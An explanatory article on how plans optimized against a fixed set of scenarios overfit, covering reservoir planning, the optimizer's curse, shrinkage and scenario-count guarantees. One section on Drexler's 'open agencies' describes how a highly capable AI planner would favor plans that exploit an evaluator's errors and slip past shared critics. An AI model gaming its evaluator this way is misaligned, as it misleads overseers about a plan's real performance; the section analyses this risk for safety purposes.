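# Overfitting of optimized plans to a fixed set of test scenarios

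## How plans are tested against sets of possible futures

Water agencies, power companies and armies make plans that have to work for decades, under conditions that nobody can forecast. One common way to choose such a plan is to simulate several candidates in a set of possible futures and prefer the one that does well in most of them. A search algorithm can automate this choice by generating hundreds of thousands of plans, scoring each one in the same futures and keeping the best. The winner may be overfitted, meaning that part of its score comes from features that help in those particular futures but not in others. An overfitted plan does worse in practice than its score suggested.

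### How a plan gets its score

An imaginary town draws all its water from one reservoir, and its manager wants a rule for how much to release. One candidate cuts deliveries by 10 percent whenever the reservoir is less than half full, and by 30 percent whenever it is less than a quarter full. Four numbers define this rule, and adjusting them could improve it. A plan can be a fixed course of action or, as here, a decision rule that covers every situation. The planner is whatever searches for good values of the four numbers, whether a person, an optimization algorithm or an AI system.

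A scenario is one fully specified future in which a computer can run the rule. For the town, it is thirty years of daily rainfall, temperature and water demand. Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, use the word for a single model run in which every uncertain quantity has a definite value. A set of scenarios is called an ensemble, and the town's ensemble has 50 simulated climates.

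The evaluator uses a simulator and a scoring method to score a rule in a given climate. For a reservoir, the simulator's core equation is that tomorrow's storage equals today's storage plus inflow, minus releases and evaporation. Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2021), in *How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness*, use a model of northern California's reservoirs that starts from this equation and adds snowmelt forecasts, flood limits and environmental flows. For the scoring method, suppose the town counts a climate as a pass if people get at least 90 percent of the water they ask for over the thirty years and the reservoir never drops below its lowest outlet.

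The rule passes in 41 of the 50 climates, so its robustness score is 82 percent. For a plan x and N scenarios:

R(x) = (number of scenarios in which x meets the threshold) / N

Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020) use this measure, which they call the "domain criterion", in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*. A planner could instead summarize the 50 results by their average, the worst result, or regret. If the rule delivers 78 percent of demand in some dry climate, and the best possible rule for that climate would deliver 85 percent, the regret is 7 points. The choice of summary matters because a rule that never cuts deliveries early might have the best average but the lowest worst-case result. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, put many such scores into one framework and describe the conditions under which they rank plans' robustness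 differently.

Governments use the same methods to manage real rivers. The operating rules for Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the two main reservoirs on the Colorado River, expire in 2026. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which is responsible for the dams, compares possible replacements across 400 potential futures in *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). One score is the percentage of months in which Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet, ten feet above the level at which Glen Canyon Dam can no longer produce power. The agency reports this score separately for four bands of river flow, the lowest of which is 15 to 42 percent below the driest decade on record, which shows roughly how low flows can get before each set of rules fails. It attaches no probabilities to the 400 futures because, it says, scientists have reached no consensus on how likely any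 given streamflow scenario is, a condition planners call deep uncertainty.

### The loop: propose, stress-test, find the failures, revise

Reclamation's approach descends from robust decision making, an iterative method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Lempert (2025) writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the method aims to improve decisions rather than predictions.

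In the town's case, the manager proposes the rule above and runs it in the 50 climates, where it fails in nine. The next step, scenario discovery, is a statistical search for a few simple conditions that separate the failures from the passes. Here it might show that eight of the nine failures combine a drought of six years or more with inflows at least 15 percent below today's. To address this weakness, the manager revises the rule so that the mild cuts begin at 60 percent full, and it then passes in 44 climates. She examines the remaining six and decides whether another round of revision is worth the harm to the town's gardens.

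The loop runs only a few times, and somebody can state a reason for each revision. For example, planners might make cuts earlier because long droughts drain the reservoir, which would also be true in most climates outside the 50. Making few revisions, and having a reason for each one, limits how closely a plan can fit the peculiarities of one ensemble.

The Colorado process mostly worked this way. States, tribes and conservation groups submitted proposals, and the Bureau of Reclamation modeled them and worked with the sponsors to refine them. Outsiders could also use the bureau's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool* to try their own ideas in its simulator, the Colorado River Simulation System.

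### How optimization entered the loop

Robust decision making starts from a list of promising plans, which Bartholomew and Kwakkel point out is hard to write when a problem has several conflicting objectives. In 2013, Joseph Kasprzyk and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to generate the list. Such an algorithm scores a population of plans, makes new plans by altering and recombining the better ones, and repeats this many thousands of times. They ran the search in a single reference scenario, then stress-tested the resulting plans against a large ensemble of scenarios.

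Optimizing against a single reference scenario can leave the reservoir with no margin of safety. Suppose that scenario is a climate much like the past, whose worst drought lasts five years. Cutting deliveries lowers a plan's score and a margin of safety doesn't raise it, so the algorithm delays the cuts until the reservoir only just stays above its outlet in the last week of that drought. In a climate with a six-year drought, the town runs out of water. Eker and Kwakkel add that the search may also miss plans that are slightly worse in the reference scenario but much better in others, because the algorithm discards them before the stress test.

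Abby Watson and Kasprzyk responded in 2017 by repeating the search in several scenarios chosen from the conditions under which the first plans had failed. Eker and Kwakkel then made the selection more systematic. They generated a large ensemble of scenarios, kept those in which every outcome fell in the worse half of its range, and from these took the small group whose members differed most from each other.

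Other researchers went further and maximized the robustness score directly. The algorithm runs every candidate plan in a whole set of scenarios and keeps the plans that do well across the set. Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared all of these approaches on the lake problem, a standard toy case in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a shallow lake that can tip permanently into a polluted state. For the search over a whole set, they drew 50 scenarios before the optimization began and used the same 50 throughout. The algorithm evaluated candidate plans 300,000 times in each of ten repetitions.

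The manager tried two rules against her 50 climates, for reasons she could explain. An algorithm may use an ensemble of the same size, but it tries hundreds of thousands of rules and selects among them by score alone.

### Search set, held-out scenarios and gap

The search set contains the scenarios whose scores guide the search for a plan. The planner uses held-out scenarios only to re-score the finished plan. Bartholomew and Kwakkel, for example, used the same 10,000 scenarios to re-score every plan their searches produced. The gap is the plan's score on the search set minus its score on held-out scenarios or in the real world.

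Suppose the town's manager buys an optimizer, and it finds a rule that passes in 47 of the 50 climates, or 94 percent. She generates 10,000 new climates in the same way as the first 50, and the rule passes in 85 percent of them, 9 points lower. The optimizer had set the severe cuts to begin when the reservoir was 23.7 percent full. That threshold let the rule pass in three of the original climates where the drought happened to break days before the reservoir would have reached its outlet. In many of the new climates, the rain comes a few days too late.

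Cohen and colleagues borrow the terms "training" and "test" scenarios from machine learning. They split 97 climate projections in different ways into training scenarios for optimizing release rules and test scenarios for evaluating them, then examined which training scenarios produced rules that performed well in testing. They also observe that studies optimizing robustness over a large set of scenarios have generally not checked how well the resulting plans perform outside that set.

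A gap between search-set and held-out scores does not prove overfitting. If the held-out climates are drier than the search set, every rule will score lower on them, including one that nobody optimized. Cohen and colleagues compare their optimized rules with the existing operating rules in the same scenarios, which separates a harder test from a worse plan. If the town's old rule also drops by 9 points on the new climates, overfitting did not cause the gap.

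### Three sources of the shortfall

The town cares about how well the rule manages a real reservoir. The rule's score on the search set can be higher than its real performance for reasons that need different remedies. Comparing four scores of the same rule helps to separate these reasons.

| | Climates | What runs the rule | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the 50 in the search set | simulator | 94% |
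| B | all the climates the same method could generate | simulator | 85% |
| C | climates as likely as they are in the world | simulator | 78% |
| D | climates as likely as they are in the world | real reservoir | 73% |

The shortfall in the world is A − D, which is 21 points, and it splits exactly:

A − D = (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − D)

The sampling part, A − B, comes from chance features of the 50 climates in the search set. It averages zero for a rule that the manager wrote down before seeing any of them, but it is positive on average for a rule chosen by the search, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. The sampling part is also the easier one to measure. With 10,000 fresh climates from the same method, the manager can estimate B to within about a point, whereas 50 would leave a standard error of five points.

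The ensemble part, B − C, comes from differences between the generated futures and those likely to occur. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) shows how many decisions go into building an ensemble. The agency combined five collections of simulated streamflow. It took all 200 sequences from three of them and 200 more from the other two, using an algorithm that fills gaps by picking the sequences that differ most from those already chosen. Before the last of these picks, it removed 996 of 5,600 sequences as too wet because it considered their high flows dubious and thought they would shift the whole set. That may well be right, but the share of these 400 futures in which something happens is not its probability, and a rule that keeps the reservoirs very full will meet fewer floods in this ensemble than it would have with the wet sequences left in.

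Adding more scenarios from the same method does not reduce this part. Held-out scenarios from a different source can expose some of it. Cohen and colleagues note that researchers use both kinds of test set, some with new draws from the uncertainties used in the search and some that describe the uncertainty in another way. For example, the town could optimize its rule on climate-model projections and re-score it on reconstructions of a sixteenth-century drought. A large drop in the score would be a warning, but a small drop would be weaker evidence that the rule will hold up, since the world may resemble neither source and nobody can compute C under deep uncertainty.

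The evaluator part, C − D, comes from flaws in the simulator or the scoring rule. Suppose the town's simulator assumes that a cut in deliveries takes effect the next day, but households and farms actually need two months to adjust. An optimizer will tend to find rules that wait until the last moment and then cut sharply, because the simulator doesn't penalize waiting. Those rules do equally well in the search set and the 10,000 held-out climates because the same simulator scores both, so the gap between the two scores is zero.

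The usual versions of the lake problem let the town change its pollution every year. Bartholomew and Kwakkel doubted that this represents real decisions, which take time to implement, so they added a version in which the town can revise its policy only once every ten years. Spotting this problem required knowledge of how towns work. Checking a simulator against history also helps, but only to a limited extent. The northern California model accurately reproduces past reservoir operations, but it may be less accurate under the rules an optimizer searches for, which differ from past operations.

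The sizes of the last two parts depend somewhat on the order in which one calculates them, since a flaw in the simulator may matter only in dry climates. Even so, a planner can have an excellent score on thousands of held-out scenarios and still know nothing about the evaluator part.

### Planners stronger than their tests

Some proposals for using very capable AI rely on the same arrangement of planner and test. Eric Drexler, a researcher writing from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, argues for "open agencies" instead of a single AI agent that plans and acts. Generative models propose many different plans on request, critics help people choose among them, other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and independent monitoring guides revisions. Drexler says that arbitrarily capable models could take any or all of these roles, and his later restatement, AI Prospects' *Framework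 for a Hypercapable World*, extends the pattern to "superintelligent-level capabilities in every role". The planner in such a system could therefore be far more capable than the people who wrote its stress tests. Drexler's answer to bad behavior among the components is to give diverse systems adversarial roles, so that they have little chance to collude. But plans can overfit without collusion. Even a planner with no intent to deceive will favor plans that benefit from the evaluator's errors if it searches for the highest score, and a critic that relies on the same evaluator will rate those plans highly. Small steps and monitoring protect better against this because they test the plan in the real world, but only where the harm shows up while there is still time to change course.

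## Why the best-scoring plan is scored too high

The town's optimized rule fell from 94 percent in its search set to 85 percent in new climates, and the optimizer's curse alone can cause a drop like that. James Smith and Robert Winkler named the curse in a 2006 paper.

### Why the winner disappoints on average

Suppose the manager tests several rules. Rule i has a true value μᵢ, say its pass rate over all the climates her method could generate, and a score Vᵢ from a limited test. The scores are unbiased: if she tested any one rule again and again on fresh climates, its scores would average out to its true value. She adopts the rule with the highest score. Call it w, for winner, and let b be the rule with the highest true value, which she cannot identify. Then:

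V_w − μ_w ≥ V_w − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The left-hand step holds because no rule has a higher true value than b, and the right-hand step because no rule has a higher score than w. Rule b is the same however the tests come out, so V_b − μ_b averages zero over all possible test results. The winner's overestimate is at least as large as V_b − μ_b in every case, so its average cannot be below zero. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the proof in this form. A blog post, *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), adds that the average is exactly zero only if the planner is certain to pick the best option.

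The winner w tends to be scored too high even when each rule's score is unbiased, because which rule wins depends partly on the errors. A rule with a large positive error is more likely to come first.

### How the overestimate grows with the number of plans

Smith and Winkler began with three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each option's score is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, so a planner who picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. The overestimate is proportional to the noise, so if scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner of three equal options looks about 4 points better than it is on average.

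More options make it worse. The highest of n independent scores is below some level v only if all n scores are, so the probability is F(v)ⁿ, where F(v) is the probability for a single score. A single score has a 0.13 percent chance of landing more than 3 standard deviations above the true value. With ten options, the chance that at least one score does so is 1.3 percent, and with 1,000 options it is 74 percent. The same formula gives the average overestimate for equal options:

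| Number of equal options | Winner's average overestimate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options the planner examines. Going from 1,000 options to a million increases it by about 50%. These figures apply only to a planner that doesn't use earlier scores to decide what to try next.

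Suppose ten rules would each pass in 85 percent of all climates, and the town's manager tests each one in its own batch of 50. On average, the best of the ten will pass in about 92 percent of its batch. Most of the 9-point drop that worried her could therefore come from choosing among only ten equally good rules.

In practice she would test all ten rules in the same 50 climates, which reduces the overestimate. Smith and Winkler show why with two equally good options, each equally likely to be scored too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75 percent of the time, and the planner picks that option. If the two errors always go the same way, the winner's score is too high only half the time, so it is right on average. A mild batch of climates raises every rule's score together and doesn't change which rule wins. The curse comes from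 luck that differs between rules, such as a threshold that happens to suit the timing of three particular droughts.

Real differences between the options also help, but less than the 2006 paper suggested. Its third figure covered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants noticed that something was wrong with the numbers, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the problem to an error in their simulation. In the corrected table, the overestimate is much larger and fades more slowly:

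| Separation Δ | Overestimate as first published | Corrected overestimate | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

A gap of one standard deviation between options removes about a third of the overestimate, not about three quarters as the old figures implied. The wrong numbers are still in circulation. For example, Ben-Haim's notes from December 2019 reproduce the original figure.

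### An inflated score and a wrong choice

The optimizer's curse inflates the winning plan's score, but that plan may still be the right one. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the optimizer isn't necessarily making bad decisions, but that a naive estimate of what those decisions are worth will be too optimistic.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026) separated the two problems with a simulation in *The best cause will disappoint you*. An imaginary charity evaluator ranks 30 programs by their estimated lives saved per million dollars. The true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50. Over 10,000 runs, the estimate for the top-ranked program was typically about 50 lives too high, or roughly 25 percent. Even so, the top-ranked program was the best one in a narrow majority of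 runs, and it was usually in the top three otherwise.

The evaluator should still fund the highest-scoring program. When every score is equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, no other way of using the scores would pick better programs on average. The inflated score is a problem for decisions that depend on the number itself. For example, a town that believes its rule will pass in 94 percent of climates may decide it doesn't need a backup well.

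Then titotal made half of the programs "speculative", with true effects no better on average but errors four times as large. The top-ranked program was a speculative one in 93 percent of runs, and this was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative programs and funding the best of the others saved nearly twice as many lives.

A reader's comment under lukeprog's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example small enough to check by hand. One box is correctly labeled as holding 50 coins. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but each of their labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest label is 60. On average, the highest of nine such labels is about 12 coins too high. Anyone who takes the box labeled 60 gets five fewer coins than they would from the box labeled 50.

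Average scores over an ensemble are also noisier for some plans than for others. The noise in a plan's average score is the spread of its results across climates, divided by the square root of the number of climates. Suppose one rule's deliveries vary by about 2 percentage points from climate to climate, and another's by about 20. Over 50 climates, the noise in their average scores is 0.3 points and 2.8 points. The town wants a robust plan, but if its optimizer searches many rules of both kinds for the best average, it will tend to return a volatile one, even if the volatile rules are no better than the steady ones.

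### The best average over a finite set of scenarios

The curse still applies when an optimizer chooses from a continuous range of plans, as it usually does, instead of a list of ten. Choosing the plan with the best average score over a finite sample of scenarios is called sample average approximation. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999) proved two facts about it in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, using costs as scores, so lower is better.

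Their first result is that the lowest average cost in the sample is, in expectation, no higher than the true cost of the best possible plan. The sample average is an unbiased estimate of the cost of any plan fixed in advance, including the best possible one. The lowest average in the sample is at most that plan's average, so its expected value is at most that plan's true cost. They attribute this bias to "inside information", meaning that the planner optimizes for a few futures as though no others could occur. With one scenario, it plans as though it knew the future exactly.

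This bias also never grows, on average, as the planner adds scenarios. Leaving out each of 51 scenarios in turn gives 51 sets of 50, and a plan's average cost over all 51 scenarios equals the mean of its average costs over those sets. A planner who optimizes over all 51 scenarios must use the same plan for every set, while one who could choose a separate plan for each set would do at least as well on each. So the lowest average cost over 50 scenarios is, on average, no higher than the lowest over 51.

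A cost function from the slides of Philpott (2022), in *Distributionally robust sample average approximation*, is simple enough to show how fast the bias shrinks. The planner chooses a number x, an uncertain quantity turns out to be z, and the cost is half the square of the difference. For the town, x might be the amount of water it contracts to buy each year and z the amount it turns out to need. The best contract is the true average need, but the manager has only N scenarios, so she uses their average. If σ² is the variance of the need, the expected costs are:

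- cost promised by the sample: (σ²/2) × (1 − 1/N)
- cost of the best possible contract: σ²/2
- true cost of her contract: (σ²/2) × (1 + 1/N)

With one scenario, the estimated cost is zero, but the true cost of her contract is twice that of the best one. With 10 scenarios, the estimate is 10 percent too low and the true cost is 10 percent above the best. With 50, both figures fall to 2 percent. Philpott shows that, in general, the estimated cost is on average no higher than the best possible cost, while the true cost of the chosen plan is never below the best possible cost. The gap between the estimated and true costs therefore combines an inflated score with a plan that is worse than it could have been.

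Bigger problems can need far more scenarios. Mak and colleagues took four planning problems from the literature. For each problem, they drew 30 separate samples of scenarios, optimized a plan for each sample, and averaged the 30 optimal costs. They then combined the 30 plans into one and estimated its cost on fresh scenarios. With samples of only 25 scenarios, the gap between the two costs was 0.1 percent for an electricity-capacity problem and 0.4 percent for a freight problem. For a telecommunications network with 89 capacity decisions and 86 uncertain demands, the gap was still 8 percent with samples of 1,000 scenarios. They also found that such gaps can be measured with fewer scenarios by comparing plans on the same ones, so that the shared sampling error cancels. Using separate scenarios, they would have needed between 17 and 4,100 times as many for the same precision.

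These guarantees cover averages taken directly over scenarios. A planner who fits a statistical model to the data and optimizes against its predictions can do worse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which, as the data grows, the model becomes perfectly stable and its error goes to zero, but the overestimate stays above a fixed amount.

### Passing every scenario

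The effect of selection is starker when planners want a plan that passes every test scenario, as they often do. A plan that fails in 10 percent of possible futures passes one random scenario with probability 0.9, and passes 50 of them with probability 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5 percent. But if a planner tries 1,000 such plans, and their failures are independent, about five will pass all 50.

Now add one plan that never fails. It always passes, so a typical search ends with about six plans that passed all 50 scenarios, only one of them sound. The test scores can't tell the planner which one it is. More scenarios quickly solve this problem:

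| Scenarios | Chance that a 10%-failure plan passes them all | Such passers among 1,000 plans | Among 300,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 5 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.03 | 8 |
| 200 | 0.00000007% | 0.0000007 | 0.0002 |

With 200 scenarios, almost every plan that passes them all is sound, even after 300,000 attempts, the number of evaluations in each of Bartholomew and Kwakkel's searches. But plans that fail only rarely are harder to detect. About 13.4 percent of plans that fail in 1 percent of futures would pass all 200 scenarios.

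The independence assumption also matters. If the 1,000 plans are near-copies that fail in the same futures, they pass or fail together. The average number of bad passers is still five, but only because there is a 0.5 percent chance that all 1,000 pass; otherwise none do. An optimizer's candidates fall somewhere between near-copies and independent plans, and nobody can tell where from their scores.

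Each plan in this example only had to clear a threshold, so nobody compared one plan with another. Marks (2013) named this version of the problem in *The Satisficer's Curse*. It is the systematic overvaluation that results when a planner accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a threshold. Marks calls it the most general of these curses. The plans that passed above all scored 100 percent on 50 scenarios, but their true pass rates average about 92 percent.

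This bias also affects planners who never run an optimizer. Suppose the manager will adopt the first rule that passes in at least 45 of 50 climates, and every rule she can think of has a true pass rate of 85 percent. Each rule has a 22 percent chance of reaching 45. If she tests five rules, each on its own batch of 50 climates, there is a 71 percent chance that at least one will reach 45, and she will then believe that its true pass rate is 90 percent or more.

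### Shrinking the score, and where the prior comes from

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, a probability distribution for the plan's true value that the planner sets before seeing the test. When the true values and the errors are independent and follow normal distributions, the combination is a weighted average:

adjusted score = α × score + (1 − α) × prior mean

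α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

In titotal's simulation the prior mean is zero, since the average program does nothing. The ordinary programs have a true spread of 100 and an error spread of 50, so α is 0.8 and an estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200. The speculative programs have an error spread of 200, so α is 0.2 and the same estimate shrinks to 50. An evaluator who ranks by adjusted scores picks an ordinary program 90 percent of the time and chooses correctly between the two kinds in 75 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent using raw scores.

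If every plan has the same α and the same prior mean, shrinking pulls all the scores toward that mean without changing their order. So when the noise is equal, the highest-scoring plan is still the best choice given the scores, even though its score is too high.

The adjusted score removes the overestimate because it is the average true value of a plan given all the scores the planner has seen. Picking the plan with the highest adjusted score uses only those scores, so the adjustment already accounts for any luck in the choice. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives a four-line proof of this and also proves that plans chosen this way are, on average, at least as good as those chosen by raw score.

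Both proofs need the right prior. Ben-Haim objects, "where do you get these pdf's?", meaning the probability distributions. If titotal's evaluator believed that the true effects of speculative programs had a spread of 400 lives instead of 100, α would be 0.8 instead of 0.2, and the estimate of 250 would shrink to 200 instead of 50. With an extremely wide prior, α approaches 1 and the scores are barely corrected. Planners never observe the true values, so they have to infer both spreads from the same noisy estimates. They also have to guess how strongly the errors are correlated and how often extreme values occur. The pass-fail example also depends on the prior. If one candidate in 1,001 is sound, one passer in six is sound, but if half of the candidates were sound, 99.5 percent of the passers would be.

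An organization that often makes similar decisions can estimate a prior from its own history. Mudd and colleagues (2026) do this for experiments at Meta in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, and report that their method has less bias than existing ones even when its modeling assumptions are substantially wrong. The charity evaluator GiveWell relies more on judgment. It multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programs by 0.13 because the evidence rests largely on follow-ups to a single experiment. Planners who rewrite a river basin's operating rules every couple of decades have no comparable record, and planners who work under deep uncertainty avoid assigning probabilities at all.

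Ben-Haim's own alternative uses no prior or other probabilities. The planner sets the worst acceptable result and picks the option that could have the largest error, relative to its error scale, and still meet that requirement. This is measured as (score − requirement) / error scale. Someone who needs 45 coins should take the exact box, which is certain to hold enough, while someone who needs 55 should take the box marked 60, because the exact box is certain to fall short. The method penalizes noisy options, but it still starts from the inflated score, so the winner's margin is inflated too.

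The town can also avoid the prior by re-scoring its chosen rule on fresh climates. The new errors had no influence on the choice, so the new score is unbiased. But scenarios held back for re-scoring can't guide the search, which is a problem when scenarios are scarce. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) offers a formula that estimates the bias and subtracts it without repeated optimization. However, *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that common correction methods make the estimate more variable, sometimes so much that a decision maker can no longer tell whether the winner is worth adopting over the current option.

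Re-scoring the chosen plan corrects its score but doesn't change which plan was chosen. It also removes only the error due to which scenarios happened to be drawn. As titotal notes, errors of any origin can produce the optimizer's curse, including bad assumptions and arithmetic mistakes. Shrinkage could discount the undeserved bonus that rules that cut late get in the town's simulator, but only if the planner already has an estimate of how wrong the simulator tends to be about such rules. Making that estimate requires a record of the simulator's past predictions compared with what real reservoirs did.

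## How many scenarios an optimized plan needs

Shrinking an inflated score requires a prior, which planners who work under deep uncertainty rarely have. With enough scenarios, they don't need one. For some kinds of problem, mathematicians can calculate how many scenarios a plan must pass before it is almost certain to pass in most other futures too, however hard the planner searched for it. These guarantees hold only for futures drawn from the same source as the search set, so they address only the sampling part of the town's shortfall.

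### A finite list of plans

Suppose a planner writes down M candidate plans, then draws N scenarios at random and keeps a plan that passes all of them. Call a plan bad if it fails in more than a share ε of futures. A bad plan passes all N with a probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is itself smaller than e^(−εN). The chance that at least one bad plan passes everything cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the separate plans, so it is below M × e^(−εN). If the planner accepts a probability δ of ending up with a bad plan, this many scenarios are enough:

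N ≥ ln(M/δ) / ε

The table uses δ = 0.01, which is 99 percent confidence.

| Plans on the list | Scenarios to rule out plans that fail in over 10% of futures | Over 1% of futures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 461 |
| 1,000 | 116 | 1,152 |
| 1,000,000 | 185 | 1,843 |
| 100,000,000 | 231 | 2,303 |

The number of scenarios needed grows slowly with the number of candidate plans because each extra scenario cuts every bad plan's chance of surviving by at least a tenth. Seven more scenarios roughly halve that chance, which offsets doubling the number of candidates. Unlike the earlier pass-fail example, this argument doesn't assume that plans fail independently. Adding up the bad plans' chances of surviving overstates the risk that at least one survives if many are near-copies, but it never understates that risk.

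The bound covers every plan on the list at once. With 185 scenarios and a million plans, there is a 99 percent chance that no bad plan on the list passes every scenario. If none does, no search can find one, even if it uses each score to decide which plan to try next. The same guarantee holds for a planner a thousand times better at searching, as long as the list stays the same.

The formula also gives an upper limit on a rule's failure rate when the number of scenarios is fixed. If a town has only 50 scenarios and a rule that it wrote in advance passes all of them, the town can be 99 percent confident that the rule fails in at most 9 percent of futures. If the town chose the rule from a list of 300,000, the limit at the same confidence is 29 percent.

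### Flexible plans need more scenarios

M is the number of plans that the search could have returned, including those it never scored. An optimizer that scores 300,000 rules may have been choosing among billions. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) proves a more general version of the bound and counts the plans by laying a grid over the adjustable numbers. If each of the four numbers in the town's rule can take 100 values, there are 100 million possible rules and the town needs 231 scenarios. A rule with ten such numbers needs 507, and a rule with 34 needs 1,612. Each additional adjustable number multiplies the possible rules by 100 and adds 46 required scenarios.

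All of these figures assume that the chosen plan passes every scenario. The town's optimized rule passed in 47 of 50. Alamo and colleagues allow for m failures with this formula:

N ≥ (1/ε) × (m + L + √(2mL)), where L = ln(M/δ)

For the list of 100 million rules, allowing three failures raises the requirement from 231 scenarios to 378. If the town instead accepts any rule that passes in 95 percent of its scenarios, and wants 99 percent confidence that the rule's true pass rate is at least 90 percent, it needs about 1,720. Distinguishing a 95 percent pass rate from a 90 percent one takes far more scenarios than testing a rule that passes them all, and planners who maximize a robustness score usually have to make that distinction.

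### Continuous choices and the scenario approach

Most plans have settings that vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible plans. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi introduced the scenario approach for such problems in 2005, and Campi and Simone Garatti later sharpened it. The method was first developed for convex problems, in which, if two plans pass in a given future, any mixture of them does too.

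For example, a water utility might buy from 34 suppliers, each of which delivers a fraction of its contracted amount that varies from one future to another. The utility wants the cheapest contracts that cover its needs in every scenario. If two sets of contracts both cover the need in a given future, so does any weighted average of them.

With only two suppliers, the problem can be drawn on paper. Each scenario is a straight line with the passing plans on one side, and the cheapest plan that passes every scenario usually sits where two lines cross. Deleting any of the other scenarios doesn't change the plan. With d adjustable amounts, at most d scenarios determine the plan. The plan also passes the other N − d, which had no influence on it, so they resemble a fresh test.

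The resemblance isn't perfect, because nobody knows in advance which d scenarios will matter. The simplest correction multiplies (1 − ε)^(N − d), a bad plan's chance of passing the rest, by the number of ways to choose d scenarios out of N. Campi and Garatti found a much tighter condition in 2008:

Σ C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β, summing over i from 0 to d − 1

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N, and β is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. The left-hand side is the probability that a fixed plan with a failure rate of exactly ε would fail in fewer than d of N random scenarios. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a simpler formula that implies it:

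N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d)

Suppose the utility with 34 suppliers wants its contracts to fail in at most 5 percent of futures, and accepts one chance in a million that the guarantee is wrong. The four methods give different requirements:

| Method | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| Simplest correction | about 4,090 |
| Simple formula | 40 × (13.8 + 34) = 1,913 |
| Alamo and colleagues' improved formula | 1,482 |
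| Campi and Garatti's exact condition | 1,366 |

No method that uses only N, d and ε can improve on the last figure, because the condition holds with equality for some problems.

Raising the confidence level requires relatively few extra scenarios in these formulas, since β appears inside a logarithm. Lowering β from one in a million to one in ten billion adds 368 scenarios to the simple formula's answer. Campi and colleagues use one in ten billion in their example, a controller that must suppress noise in a system with four uncertain parameters. The problem has three adjustable numbers, and they drew 5,206 possible systems. The resulting controller keeps the variance of the output below 1.16 in at least 99 percent of systems. A controller tuned to the most likely parameters worked better for those parameters, but its output variance exceeded 1.16 in another system within the uncertain range.

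A plan can have far less real flexibility than its number of adjustable settings suggests. *Efficient Scenario Generation for Chance-constrained Economic Dispatch Considering Ambient Wind Conditions* (2023) cites a power generation scheduling problem with 864 decision variables, where the number that determines how many scenarios are needed is only 3 to 5. At the utility's ε and β, the simple formula requires 35,113 scenarios with d = 864 and 753 with d = 5.

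Plans that react to events also gain settings quickly. In *Scenario-based Stochastic MPC for systems with uncertain dynamics* (2022), a controller can adjust each decision to every earlier shock, so the number of settings grows with the square of the planning period. With one decision and one measured quantity per year, a 30-year plan has 465 settings and a 60-year plan has 1,830. The paper's numerical example still worked well with far fewer scenarios than the theory required. The theoretical bounds give a number of scenarios that is always enough, and a planner who uses fewer may still get a good plan, but without a guarantee.

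The town's release rule isn't convex, because in some climates two different thresholds may both work while a threshold between them fails. Without convexity, the number of settings may not limit a rule's flexibility at all. For example, a rule that cuts deliveries on day t whenever sin(kt) is positive has only one setting, k. By choosing k, the planner can still produce any pattern of cuts on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, for as many such days as they like, because the decimal places of k can encode the whole pattern.

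### Counting the scenarios that shaped the plan

A planner can solve the problem first and then count the scenarios whose removal would change the solution, instead of counting settings beforehand. Campi and Garatti (2016), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, proved that this count also gives a guarantee. They tested it by drawing 1,000 random points in a space of 100 dimensions and finding the smallest sphere containing all of them. This problem has 101 adjustable numbers, the sphere's radius and the 100 coordinates of its center.

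Only 28 points lay on the surface and held the sphere in place. Based on that count, the new bound put the share of future points that would fall outside the sphere at no more than 6.71 percent. The older bound, based on 101 settings, gave 15.17 percent. The true share was 3.67 percent. In 500 repetitions, between 20 and 43 points held the sphere in place, and the new bound was correct every time.

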